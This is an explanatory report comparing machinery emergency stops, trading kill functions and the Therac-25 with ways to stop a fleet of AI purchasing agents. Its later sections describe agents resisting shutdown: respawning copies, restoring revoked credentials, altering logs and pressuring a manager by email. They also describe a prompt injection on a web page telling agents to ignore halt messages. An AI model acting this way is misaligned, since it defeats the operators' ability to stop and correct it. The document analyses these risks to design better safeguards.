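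### AI harms that a human stop can and cannot prevent

A human stop is useful when harm builds up slowly or when people can undo it. Suppose a bank's credit scoring system wrongly refuses 200 loans a day and staff notice after five days. Stopping the system prevents further refusals, and the bank can reconsider the first 1,000. Some applicants may have lost a house purchase by then, so an earlier safeguard would still be better.

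Other harms are done before anyone can react. An agent with full access to a company's files could delete a customer database in two seconds, or email it to the wrong person. A stop button might keep the agent from harming a second database, but to protect the first, the company has to act in advance by denying the agent permission to delete files, requiring approval for each deletion, or keeping a backup the agent cannot reach.

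Sometimes the stop cannot reach the danger. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own computers, and those copies will keep running even if the developer shuts down its own servers. Each user can stop their own copy, but someone using it to commit fraud has no reason to. The four capabilities in H.R. 9917, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, have the same limit because they concern systems that the company itself operates or hosts.

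Machines have a similar limit, since the button on one press does not stop an identical press in another factory. But a press is large and its maker can often trace its buyer, whereas copies of an AI model can spread without any record. The developer's last reliable chance to control those copies is before publication, which corresponds to the first step in the order of risk reduction.

### Dangers that nobody foresaw

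The stop is still useful despite these limits, mainly because it does not depend on predicting the hazard correctly. A designer chooses guards after listing the hazards, so a hazard missing from the list may have no guard. A person at an emergency stop can respond to smoke, a strange noise or a colleague's shout without knowing the cause. Under ISO 13850, the function is meant for emergencies that arise from human behaviour or from "an unexpected hazardous event".

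The argument is stronger for machines that learn. Under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer must assess any hazards from self-evolving behaviour that, when the machine goes on sale, are foreseeable as part of its intended evolution. That duty does not cover behaviour that nobody could foresee. General-purpose AI models can do far more than a press, so their developers are even less likely to list every hazard.

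The first difficulty with relying on this argument is that someone has to recognise the danger. ISO 13850 lists factors for deciding which section of machinery each button stops, and one is whether people can recognise a hazardous situation, for example by sight, noise or smell. Faulty purchase orders may look just like good ones on a screen. A stop for an AI system is therefore much less useful without records and alerts that reveal unusual behaviour.

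Some automatic safeguards also work against unforeseen dangers. A fence keeps people away from a robot arm whatever makes the arm swing. The Regulation uses the same approach for self-evolving machines, whose control systems must not let them act beyond their defined task and movement space. A limit on what an agent may buy or delete would likewise hold whether a faulty price, a malicious instruction or something unforeseen prompted the agent's action.

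There is still a good case for requiring an emergency stop. It may be the only thing left to try when a limit fails, and fitting one usually costs little compared with the harm it might prevent. But the stop is a backup, and having one does not justify a manufacturer leaving out a guard against a danger it already knows about. A later section covers the accident data, which bear on how much the stop achieves in practice.

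### Whether AI rules require anything in front of the stop

The EU AI Act comes closest to the machinery model. Under Article 9, providers of high-risk systems must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add control measures where appropriate for risks they cannot eliminate. They must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Article 14 directs human oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements.

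The Act therefore sets an order for reducing risk, with oversight late in it. But it has no equivalent to the last sentence of machinery law's emergency stop clause, which makes the stop a backup to other safeguards and "not a substitute" for them. Suppose a provider knows that its recruitment system sometimes rejects qualified applicants, and the only control measure in its risk file is a stop button for the personnel manager. A machinery inspector could reject the equivalent design under the backup rule alone, but an AI authority would have to show that a better measure was feasible or that the stop was not an adequate control for this risk.

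H.R. 9917 is mainly about the means of stopping a model. Its optional graduated measures, such as limiting a model's speed, could serve as safeguards if they were always on, but the bill makes them responses to evidence of a credible risk. A company could therefore provide the four mandatory capabilities with a working shutdown system and no permanent limit on what its model can do.

The British clause NC12 would have required safeguards only after a first catastrophe or near miss, when operators would have had to prevent a repeat before resuming operations.

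## Deciding what must stop: motor power and running software

The emergency stop clause requires a machine's hazardous process to stop, but the designer decides what happens to the power. Electrical standards number the options as stop categories 0, 1 and 2. Software designers have more options, because a running service has several parts and stopping one can leave the others running.

### Three ways to stop a motor

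The categories come from the electrical standard IEC 60204-1.

- **Category 0** cuts power at once. It suits a small belt conveyor, because friction halts the belt almost immediately.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts power. It suits a lathe with a heavy chuck (the rotating clamp that holds the workpiece). With the power off, the chuck might coast for 20 seconds, whereas the drive might brake it in 3.
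- **Category 2** brings the machine to rest under control and keeps the power on. A milling machine might use it to hold its cutting head in position while the next part arrives.

An emergency stop may use category 0 or 1, according to *E-Stop*, a guide from the safety sensor maker Leuze. Category 2, which leaves the power on, is for other purposes, such as the operational stop. While the power is on, only the control system keeps the motor still, and a fault in that system may be why somebody pressed the button.

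Category 0 depends on the fewest parts, since only the disconnection has to work. Category 1 often stops heavy machinery faster, but the drive has to brake correctly. Designers can limit that weakness with a timer that cuts the power after a few seconds, whether or not the braking has worked.

### Safe torque off

On older machines, a heavy-duty switch called a contactor disconnects the motor from its power supply. Many modern drives instead have a built-in function called safe torque off, defined in the drive standard IEC 61800-5-2. This function removes the motor's turning force but leaves the drive connected to the mains.

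A typical drive converts the mains supply to direct current. Six transistors switch that current on and off thousands of times a second to feed the motor's three windings. The pattern of switching produces a rotating magnetic field, which turns the motor. Safe torque off blocks the signals that switch the transistors, so the field can no longer rotate and the motor cannot drive anything.

A designer can set the function to trigger immediately for a category 0 stop, or after controlled braking for a category 1 stop. The drive's electronics stay on, so the machine can keep track of its position and report faults.

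Safe torque off does not brake, so a spinning motor coasts and a raised load may fall. It also leaves dangerous voltages inside the drive, so an electrician must still isolate the machine before opening the cabinet. Leuze draws the same distinction between an "E-Stop", which ends dangerous movement, and an "E-Off", which ends the flow of energy. The European Union's Machinery Regulation deals with isolation separately, in section 1.6.3, which lets some circuits stay connected, for example to hold parts or protect information, if the manufacturer takes special steps to keep operators safe.

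### When cutting the power creates the danger

Leuze points out that a vertical machine axis without a brake can drop when its power goes off. A crane's load or a steel sheet hanging from an electromagnet would do the same. Under section 1.2.6 of the Regulation, a power failure must not cause a moving part or a held piece to fall.

Designers usually solve the problem by making the safe condition independent of electricity. A hoist can have a brake that is held shut by springs and needs power to open. A gripper can use permanent magnets that hold the sheet without current and need an electrical pulse to release it. The emergency stop can then cut the power without the machine dropping its load.

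The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, adds a "normal stop" that should not release the load unintentionally. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, the normal stop is also meant to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. Workers who can halt a robot gently have less reason to use the emergency stop for routine jobs.

A balancing robot is harder to stop safely because it needs power to stay upright. If a 70-kilogram two-legged robot falls and its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 550 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram toolbox dropped from 5.6 metres. A category 0 stop could therefore injure the person it was meant to protect. The robot could kneel before losing power, as in category 1, but this takes time and requires working balance control. If the balance control has failed, no stop category gives a good result, and the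 remaining protection is to keep people out of the area where the robot could fall.

The international standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1, is still a draft. ISO describes it as covering industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", whether they have legs or wheels. The public description does not specify which stop categories will be acceptable. Novanta, a component maker on the working group, presents loss of stability as the central design problem in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*. Work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put its completion in mid-2028.

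### Stopping the machines next to it

Section 1.2.4.4 of the Regulation extends the stop to related equipment only where keeping it running may be dangerous. The designer therefore has to assess each piece of connected equipment.

At the car-door press, the robot has to stop with the press. If a conveyor delivers the steel sheets, it may have to stop too, or sheets could pile up and fall. An extractor fan that removes fumes from nearby welding should keep running, because stopping it would create a new hazard.

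In the wiring Leuze describes for such a group, each machine's controller sends its emergency stop signal to a central controller, which passes it on to whichever other machines need to stop. Leuze advises that a button should, where appropriate, act on the whole area visible from it. A button that stops only part of that area needs a label, but Leuze complains that ISO 13850 does not make clear what the label should look like.

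### What is running in a fleet of agents

The same item-by-item check is possible for the wholesaler's 400 purchasing agents. Six things may be active when somebody decides to stop them:

- **Model servers** run the AI model and return each agent's next step. They may belong to another company.
- **The scheduler** is the program that starts agents, gives them work and replaces any that fail.
- **Queued jobs** are orders that agents have decided on but not yet sent.
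- **Credentials** are the passwords, keys and temporary access tokens that let agents into suppliers' systems.
- **Sent orders** are already with suppliers, whose staff may be packing the goods.
- **Delegated tasks** run on other firms' systems. A haulage company's own agent might be booking lorries for the deliveries.

No single technical action ends all six.

| Action | What it ends | What it can leave running |
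|---|---|---|
| Stopping inference | New decisions by the model | The scheduler, queued jobs, sent orders, delegated tasks |
| Revoking credentials | New logins to suppliers' systems | The agents themselves, access tokens that have not expired, sent orders, delegated tasks |
| Killing the agents' processes | The work each agent is doing | The scheduler, which may start new agents; queued jobs, sent orders, delegated tasks |
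| Cutting power in one region | Everything on the computers there | The other region, sent orders, delegated tasks |

Stopping inference is the first capability listed in the AI Kill Switch Act before the U.S. Congress, but it does not stop orders already in the queue, which can be sent without the model. If 2,000 faulty orders are waiting and an ordinary program sends them at 40 a second, they will keep going out for 50 seconds after the last agent stops.

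Revoking credentials may not take effect immediately, because many systems issue temporary tokens and check only that a token is genuine and has not expired. If the tokens last 15 minutes and suppliers make no further check, the fleet could place up to 40 × 900 = 36,000 more orders. To prevent this, the suppliers would have to check each token against a revocation list, or the wholesaler would have to use tokens that expire much sooner.

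Killing processes can fail because a scheduler set to keep 400 agents running treats missing agents as a fault and replaces them, which normally makes the service reliable. Cutting the power in one region can fail in the same way if the scheduler moves the work to the other region. The fleet would return to 40 orders a second, and staff might conclude that the stop had never worked.

Cutting the power also takes away the records staff need to cancel the faulty orders. Machinery law's exception for circuits that protect information suggests a better design, in which the logs and the cancellation system stay on after the agents stop. The wholesaler may also be unable to cut the power. Nikki Bhargava, a technology lawyer at Reed Smith, notes in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that companies cannot simply unplug systems that are not on their premises.

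A workable stop would first block orders at the point where they leave the company's systems, then pause the scheduler and freeze the queue, then revoke the credentials and end the agents' processes. Cancellation messages to suppliers and the haulage company would follow. This resembles a category 1 stop, except that the most urgent step, blocking outgoing orders, comes first and does not depend on the agents behaving properly.

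The last step is the hardest to guarantee. Section 1.2.4.4 works because one party designs the press and robot to operate as a group and can wire them together. But the wholesaler and the haulage company may have connected their systems through a public interface without ever discussing an emergency. Unless a contract obliges the haulage company to accept a cancellation, its agent can keep booking lorries.

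### The kill function in algorithmic trading

EU financial regulation already has a stop rule for software that places orders. Article 12 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 says that an investment firm that trades by algorithm must be able to withdraw "any or all of its unexecuted orders" immediately in an emergency, from every trading venue it uses. These include orders from individual traders, trading desks and, where applicable, clients.

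The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client was responsible for each order. Without that information, it could cancel every order but could not pick out the faulty ones. The wholesaler would need the same records to withdraw one agent's orders and leave those of the other 399 in place.

When firms asked whether they had to build one button for all their systems, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, replied in *Kill functionality* (2017) that they did not. A firm may combine switches and procedures to suit its systems, as long as a single decision can immediately withdraw all its orders or any subset of them. Similarly, a company with five AI agent platforms could keep five technical controls, but nobody should have to get five separate approvals during an emergency.

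The recipient of the orders can operate a second stop. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires a trading venue to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders, for example when the member asks because it is technically unable to cancel them itself. The equivalent would be a supplier that could reject all of the wholesaler's pending orders after a telephone call.

ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) extends the reasoning to outsourced algorithms, which a firm should be able to suspend without the provider's consent or help. It also lists changes after which firms should consider retesting, including changes to the kill switch's logic. Retesting makes sense because a stop that worked last year may not reach a system added since.

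The trading rule leaves a gap because Article 12 covers orders that exist when the firm acts but does not itself require the firm to halt the algorithm that produces them. If the algorithm keeps running, new orders can replace the cancelled ones. Other provisions of the same regulation partly address this, for example by limiting how often a strategy may repeat itself automatically.

#### Knight Capital, 2012

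The failure of the US broker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012, before the European rule existed, shows how badly an improvised stop can go. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the cause to a missing update on one of eight servers. On that server, a new kind of customer order activated an old function that no longer counted the shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders to the market after each customer's request was complete.

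Staff tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made the problem worse by activating the old function on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second.

The SEC found that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight had people who understood the system, but they tried to repair it when they should have disconnected it. An AI company could make the same mistake by replacing a faulty model with an earlier version while its agents are still acting.

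Stopping the orders also left Knight with positions it had never meant to take. In 80 stocks it had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold, and in 74 others it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. A kill function used in the first minute would have prevented most of the trades, but Article 12 does not provide for reversing trades that have already gone through.

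#### Citigroup, 2022

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered a basket worth $444 billion. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, automatic blocks stopped $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in small pieces over the rest of the day.

The trader placed the order at 08:56 and cancelled it at 09:10. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of what it had received, and further automatic controls had suspended orders worth $163 billion. Citigroup lost $48 million. The cancellation worked because most of the basket was still waiting to be sold. The same reasoning supports holding an AI agent's orders briefly before release, so that they can still be cancelled.

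The staff assigned to watch for such errors did not trigger the stop. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority records that one monitoring system filtered out most of the suspension alerts and that a team covering for absent colleagues did not react to 284 others. The authority also criticised Citigroup for testing its systems separately without following orders from one to the next. A stop test for the agent fleet should likewise follow an order from the agent to the supplier, because each part might pass its own test while a queue between them stayed open.

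### Emergency power-off in computer rooms

The stop rule for computer rooms in the United States only requires cutting electrical power. The rule is Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, a model code that states and cities adopt into law. It requires a way to disconnect the electronic equipment in the room or in a designated zone, and a similar way to disconnect the ventilation serving that area. Battery backup must disconnect as well. Authorised staff and emergency responders must be able to reach the controls in a fire.

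This is an emergency switching-off function. It protects firefighters from live equipment and stops fans from spreading smoke, regardless of which programs are running. However, one press can end the work of every customer in the room.

People have long shut down computers by accident. The Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, traces "molly-guard", a protective cover for a switch, to a programmer's small daughter who tripped the main switch of an IBM computer twice in one day. Visitors to data centres have also mistaken a power-off button near the exit for the door release. In April 2007 a contractor deliberately broke the glass over the power-off button at the data centre of California's electricity grid operator and cut the power to its computers.

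Owners respond by adding covers and alarms or by avoiding the button. Article 645 is optional. It relaxes some wiring rules for rooms that meet its conditions, so an owner who follows the ordinary rules can leave the button out. The code also exempts certain critical systems from the remote control if, among other conditions, qualified staff are always available to show responders how to disconnect the power.

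ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop on a press to be designed so that people can use it without weighing the consequences. A button that might shut down a hospital's records along with a faulty AI agent cannot meet that requirement. If an AI stop mandate relied on cutting power to a whole room, staff would have good reason to hesitate, and agents in another region would keep running.

### Naming the process or the effect

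When an emergency stop cuts the power to a robot arm, the brakes must still absorb the energy of its motion. An arm with a moving mass of 50 kilograms at 2 metres per second carries ½ × 50 × 2² = 100 joules. Once the brakes have turned that energy into heat, the arm cannot move again without a new supply of energy, provided that nothing is raised, under pressure or held by a spring. Anyone can also see that the arm is still, because it is in one place.

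Software has no equivalent of cutting power to a motor. A halted program can remain on disk and resume a week later, and stopping it doesn't affect copies elsewhere. Its effects can also continue after it stops, as when a supplier ships an order placed by an agent that no longer exists. The fact that a program has stopped is therefore weak evidence that the danger is over.

In a press, stopping the process also stops its harmful effect, because the die can't crush anyone once it stops moving. The drafter of an AI rule has to choose whether the rule names the process or the effect. A rule that names a process, such as inference, is easy to test, and whoever runs the process can comply without knowing what every customer is doing. But a company could comply fully by stopping inference while 2,000 orders already in a queue were still processed.

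A rule that names the effect to be stopped would cover every way of producing it. For the wholesaler, it might require that no new order from any of the company's accounts reach a supplier more than five seconds after the stop command. An inspector could test this by sending the command during a drill and counting the orders that arrive after the deadline. The rule would still apply if the company replaced its scheduler or its model.

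Requiring a model's effects to stop also has problems. A model supplier with thousands of business customers cannot list all the consequences of its model's output, let alone stop them. Blocking one effect may also leave an agent free to cause another. For example, an agent that can no longer place orders through a vendor's website might email the vendor's sales staff instead.

Under the better rule, whoever controls the connection to the outside world must stop a specified effect, and whoever runs the model must stop a specified process. The wholesaler should have to stop orders leaving and then end the agents that produced them, so that the agents cannot find another way to send orders. The model supplier should have to stop inference for a given customer on request. Neither step would recall goods already on a lorry, so the wholesaler should also have to identify the orders its agents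 have sent and try to cancel them. Article 12 already requires trading firms to keep the records needed to do this.

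## Keeping the stop separate from the controls it overrides

People press an emergency stop when something has gone wrong, and the faulty part may be the controller that runs the machine. If the stop command has to pass through that controller, a single fault can both cause the danger and disable the stop.

A conveyor that brings steel sheets to a car-door press might have a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads the buttons and switches the motor. The cheapest way to add an emergency stop would be to connect a red button to a spare input and add a line to the program that switches off the motor. But if the program froze or the motor's output stuck on, the conveyor would keep running even when someone pressed the button.

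Electronic outputs are a particular concern. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a handbook from the German accident insurers' research institute, compares them with relays, which are switches worked by an electromagnet. Nothing pulls a relay's contacts closed when there is no current in its coil. But an internal fault can make a transistor conduct when it should be off, which could start a dangerous movement.

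The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires that faults in the control system's hardware or logic do not lead to hazardous situations, and that nothing prevents the machine from stopping once someone has given the command. It does not prescribe a separate stop circuit, but the conventional way to meet these requirements is a stop circuit that does not pass through the programmable logic controller (PLC).

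### From the red button to the motor

Siemens' *Emergency stop with monitored start in Category 4 according to EN 954-1* (2005) describes such a circuit, which needs no programming. On the conveyor it would work as follows:

1. The red button has two contacts, each in its own low-voltage circuit. Pressing the button forces both contacts open.
2. A monitoring relay, also called a safety relay, detects the break and cuts the current to the coils of two contactors.
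3. The contactors open. They sit one behind the other in the motor's supply line, so either one can cut the power.
4. Before a restart, the relay checks that both button contacts have closed again and that both contactors are open.

The circuit has two channels, or separate paths for the stop command, so that one can fail without disabling the stop.

| Fault | Why the motor still stops | How the fault comes to light |
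|---|---|---|
| One button contact stays closed | The other contact opens | The relay detects that the contacts disagree and blocks the restart |
| A wire to the button breaks | The break has the same effect as pressing the button | The conveyor stops at once |
| An output contact in the monitoring relay welds shut | The relay's other output contact opens | The relay's internal checks block the restart |
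| A contactor welds shut | The other contactor opens | The welded contactor's feedback contact stays open, and the relay blocks the restart |

The feedback contact is a small extra contact that closes only when the contactor's main contacts have opened. A rigid link makes all the contacts move together, so if one welds, the others cannot move (Occupational Health & Safety, 2005). The feedback contact therefore cannot wrongly indicate that a welded contactor has opened.

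Without feedback, a welded contactor could go unnoticed for years because the other one would still stop the motor. If the second contactor then welded too, the stop would fail. Some machines on sale lack the necessary parts, and a later section covers one sold in Britain in 2026 without a stop relay.

Most of these checks happen only when someone uses the circuit, so a contact that sticks the day after a test can go undetected until the next press. In one of their worked examples, Hauke and colleagues assume that the operator makes sure each button is pressed at least once a year, whereas Siemens assumes a weekly test. The next section explains how engineers grade the reliability of such circuits and when a certified safety PLC can replace the relay.

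### What the stop overrides and what it must leave alone

The PLC still starts and stops the conveyor in normal use, but the motor gets power only if the contactors are also closed. The PLC can command movement in any operating mode, but it cannot restore power that the stop circuit has cut. The stop takes priority because of the contactors' position in the supply line, which a programming error cannot change.

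The 2015 edition of ISO 13850 requires the emergency stop to override all other functions and operations in every mode, and no start command may take effect on anything it has stopped. This matters most during maintenance, when a machine may run with a guard open and the emergency stop is one of the few protections left.

However, the stop must not impair other protective functions. The standard gives fire suppression and the release of trapped people as examples. If a worker is inside the press's fence when a colleague hits the button, the release that lets the worker out must still work. Brakes and magnetic clamps may also need to keep operating.

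A stop for the wholesaler's purchasing agents would need the same two-part rule. The stop should override a "rush order" mode that skips the usual approvals, but leave the spending monitor running. If the stop command shut down the monitor ten seconds before it reached the last agents, nothing would check the orders they sent in those ten seconds.

### When one event disables both channels

Two channels help only if they fail independently. A power surge could weld both contactors, or a forklift could crush a cable that carries both button circuits. Engineers call this common-cause failure.

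Suppose each contactor fails to open once in 10,000 stops. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million stops. But if 2% of failures have a cause that affects both contactors, they fail together about once in 500,000 stops, or 200 times as often. At 10%, they fail together about once in 100,000 stops, only ten times less often than a single contactor fails. Hauke and colleagues consider 2% tolerable and judge that at 10% the benefit of a second channel is almost gone.

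The true percentage is hard to measure, so the standard ISO 13849-1 uses a checklist of eight precautions worth 100 points in total. A two-channel design needs at least 65 points.

| Precaution | Points |
|---|---|
| Protection against contamination and electromagnetic interference | 25 |
| Different technologies, designs or physical principles in each channel | 20 |
| Physical separation of the channels | 15 |
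| Protection against overloads such as excess voltage | 15 |
| Protection against other environmental conditions | 10 |
| Well-tried components | 5 |
| Analysis of possible failures during development | 5 |
| Training for designers and maintenance staff | 5 |

The emergency stop circuit in the handbook scores 70 without any points for different technologies, so a designer can use two identical contactors. That is reasonable for parts that mostly wear out, because two contactors seldom wear out at the same time. It would be a poor rule for software, because two copies of a stop program contain the same bugs, and an input that crashes one will probably crash the other. Likewise, if a company uses a second copy of an AI model to monitor the first, a document that misleads one may mislead both.

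The handbook also advises against routing two channels through the same integrated circuit. An equivalent mistake in the agent fleet would be to build a separate stop for each cloud region but put both behind the same administrator password. If that password expired, staff could not use either stop.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine for treating cancer. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), removed some of the independent protection that an earlier model had. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traced the consequences through lawsuits and regulators' files.

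The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. The X-ray mode needed a beam current about 100 times as strong, because a filter in the beam's path absorbed much of the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive the strong beam without the filter.

On the earlier Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks guarded against unsafe operation. AECL relied more on software for these tasks in the Therac-25 and chose not to carry over all the hardware. Its 1983 safety analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, apparently without considering software errors. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, which caused deaths and serious injuries.

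The Therac-20 contained the same software error that investigators later linked to two Therac-25 overdoses in Tyler, Texas, but its hardware interlocks prevented any injuries. The two machines differed in other ways, and Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on a single cause. Even so, the comparison is good evidence that independent hardware can prevent harm from a software error that nobody has found.

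A human stop would not have solved the problem. In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the machine shut itself down after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator told it to proceed, and this repeated until the machine required a full reset. The machine's radiation sensors gave low readings because the beam was too strong for them. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, when a typical treatment was about 200. A typical treatment room had an emergency switch, but an operator who trusted the display had no reason to use it.

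A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate device to check the turntable's position, and Canadian regulators asked for one in November 1985. AECL instead changed the existing switches and the software that read them, and claimed this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Four more overdoses followed. By February 1987, the US Food and Drug Administration had concluded that software alone could not ensure safe operation. AECL's corrections included the turntable check and a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after a single unsafe pulse.

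Leveson and Turner conclude that designers should treat all of a system's software as a single component, whose failure must not be enough to cause an accident. In *The Therac-25*, written about thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. An interlock that looks separate may therefore depend on the program it is supposed to guard against.

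### Five places to put an AI stop

The wholesaler could build a stop for its purchasing agents into the model's instructions, the agent program, the cloud account, the servers' management hardware or the power supply. Each stop would depend on different parts of the system.

The model's instructions, which describe the agent's task, could tell the model to stop ordering when it receives a halt message. This stop shares everything with the agent, because the model has to read the message, interpret it correctly and obey. If the model has gone wrong, it may do none of these. A supplier's web page could also contain hidden text telling agents to ignore halt messages, which might disable the stop in all 400 agents.

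The agent program is the ordinary code that passes information to the model and carries out the actions the model chooses. It could check a stop setting before every action and, if the stop was set, refuse to continue whatever the model's output. The stop would not depend on the model's judgement, but it would run in the same program and on the same computer as the agent. If the program froze while another process was sending a batch of orders, it would never reach the next check. An agent with permission to edit files on that computer could also change or delete the check.

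From the cloud account, staff can shut down the agents' computers or block their network traffic without relying on any program running on them. But the stop and the agents still share the cloud company's login system and control software, so an agent with an administrator's credentials could switch the computers back on. The wholesaler should control the stop from a separate account that no agent can use. Staff also need a way to reach the stop when the login system fails, because agents that have already logged in might keep working.

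Many servers contain a second, smaller computer called a baseboard management controller, which can switch the server off even when the operating system has frozen. It has its own processor and often its own network connection, but it shares the server's circuit board and power supply, and its software may have bugs or security holes. Customers who rent computing power usually cannot reach this controller, so the cloud company would have to operate the stop.

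One way to stop the agents is to cut their power with a circuit breaker. A hand-operated breaker shares no software with the agents, but if staff operate the breaker over a network the agents also use, an agent might be able to reach it. Either kind has the same drawback as the computer-room button, because it stops every customer's work at once.

The stops that share least with the agents tend to halt the most unrelated work. The wholesaler could avoid some of this trade-off by combining two narrower stops: the block on outgoing orders, controlled from a separate account, and the suppliers' power to reject orders after a telephone call. Either would be enough to stop an order, just as either of two contactors in one supply line can cut the power. The two stops also involve different companies, staff and means of communication.

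The fleet also needs a counterpart to the feedback contact. A status page that lists every agent as "stopped" is weak evidence that they have stopped if the agents' own program produces it. The Therac-25's dose display was weak evidence of the dose for the same reason. A count of orders reaching the suppliers would be better evidence.

### When the system can act on its own stop

A welded contactor stays closed whether or not anyone wants to stop the motor, and it does nothing to disable the other contactor. Engineers can therefore estimate how often contactors fail and combine the figures.

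A capable AI agent may act on its surroundings, including the equipment and people meant to stop it. It might start a copy of its task on another computer, restore a credential that staff had revoked or change a log. An agent with the goal of keeping the warehouse full could do this without any desire to survive, if it treated a stop as one more obstacle to a delivery. In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

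This behaviour undermines the failure calculation for two stop channels, which assumes that the channels fail independently. An agent that finds a way round one stop may look for a way round the other. A successful drill is also less reassuring if the agent can tell that it is a drill.

Machinery law has begun to deal with part of this problem. Under section 1.2.1 of the European Union's Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. The machine must not change its own settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while it is learning. Section 1.1.9 requires machines to collect evidence of any intervention in their software. Similar rules for the agent fleet would deny agents permission to change the stop and require a record of attempts, kept where the agents cannot edit it.

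Technical separation does not stop an agent from influencing the person who decides whether to use the stop. An agent that can send email might warn the purchasing manager that a stop will lose the company its largest customer. The warning could be true, false or one-sided, and the manager might hesitate for ten minutes while orders went out. ISO 13850's rule that nobody should have to weigh the consequences before pressing the button helps because it makes such warnings less relevant to the decision. To apply this rule, the wholesaler would need a stop that is safe to use on suspicion and staff with standing permission to use it. Those staff should also have information about the orders from a source other than the agents.

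### Separation may be easier for hosted models

AI developers arguably start with an advantage over machine builders. A press manufacturer has to buy and wire extra contactors to separate the stop from the controller. A company that hosts an AI model already controls the servers, networks and account systems the model runs on, which it built for other purposes, such as billing and allocating computing power. It can refuse a customer's requests or shut down the model's servers without the model's cooperation. An agent that needs the hosted model for every decision then cannot make any new decisions.

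This argument is convincing for a model that only answers requests and has no access to the systems that host it. It is weaker if the developer lets the model write or operate those systems, because a fault in the model could then affect its stop. Hosting also does not help with downloaded copies of a model or with orders already in a queue.

Hosting therefore makes separation possible but does not guarantee it, and Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act does not expressly require the "stop" button to be independent of the system it stops. A drafter could require the stop to work even when the agent program has frozen, and without relying on any account or credential that the agent can use. An inspector could also test this with the drill that counts orders arriving after a stop command, by freezing the agent program first.

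## Deciding when software may carry the stop command

The relay circuit on the conveyor needs no program, but this kind of wiring becomes awkward on a large production line. Suppose 20 emergency stop buttons are wired in series. Pressing any of them stops the line, but the relay detects only a break somewhere in the loop, and staff may have to walk the line to find it. A programmable controller with a separate input for each button could identify the right one at once, and engineers could change which machines each button stops without rewiring. But the stop would then depend on software, which may contain undiscovered errors.

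### From a ban to conditional approval

NFPA 79 is the National Fire Protection Association's US electrical standard for industrial machinery. For a category 0 emergency stop, which cuts power at once, NFPA (1997) allowed only hardwired electromechanical components. The stop could not depend on electronic logic, whether hardware or software, or on commands sent over a network. A category 1 stop could use electronics to brake the machine, but electromechanical components had to finally cut the power.

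The European position was less definite. Ives (2006) writes in *Explaining the changes in the 2006 version of BS EN 60204-1* that the 1998 British edition of IEC 60204-1 discouraged programmable equipment in safety controls but did not ban it. Ives was a consultant at Pilz, which sells such equipment.

In 2002, a new edition of the American rule kept the hardwired requirement but made an exception for electronic logic and networks "listed" for category 0 emergency stops, which means that a recognised testing organisation has approved the product for that use. Control Design's *There's safety in machines* (2007) reproduces the conditions. After any single failure, the system had to bring the machine to a safe state and keep it there until somebody corrected the fault, and the correction could not itself start the machine. The system had to protect people as well as a hardwired one would, and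 its design had to follow an approved standard. Even when software carried the stop command, an electromechanical part such as a contactor still had to make the final cut in power.

Europe followed in June 2006, when a new edition of EN 60204-1 dropped the remarks on programmable systems and networks from its emergency stop clause. Ives considered the acceptance of programmable safety systems the most important change in the standard.

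Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops* (2006), which quotes Siemens' representative on the NFPA 79 committee, attributes the American revision to techniques that companies in Europe had pioneered over the previous decade. Machine builders interviewed for Control Design's *NFPA 79* (2003) welcomed it for practical reasons, such as less wiring and quicker fault-finding. None of these accounts compares accident rates on machines with wired stops to those on machines with programmable stops. The committees seem to have relied on experience elsewhere and new ways of certifying electronics, rather than on injury data.

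A year after the American change, US customers still tended to specify hardwired stops. An engineer at the packaging machine builder Klockner Bartelt told Control Design that a program is easier to modify without permission than a relay circuit, which nobody can alter from outside. In 2006 the United Kingdom voted against the European adoption of ISO 13849-1, the standard for grading safety controls. According to the British foreword to ISO's text, the national committee feared the standard might lead to complex programmable systems that were not safe enough for their purpose.

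### IEC 61508 and the safety PLC

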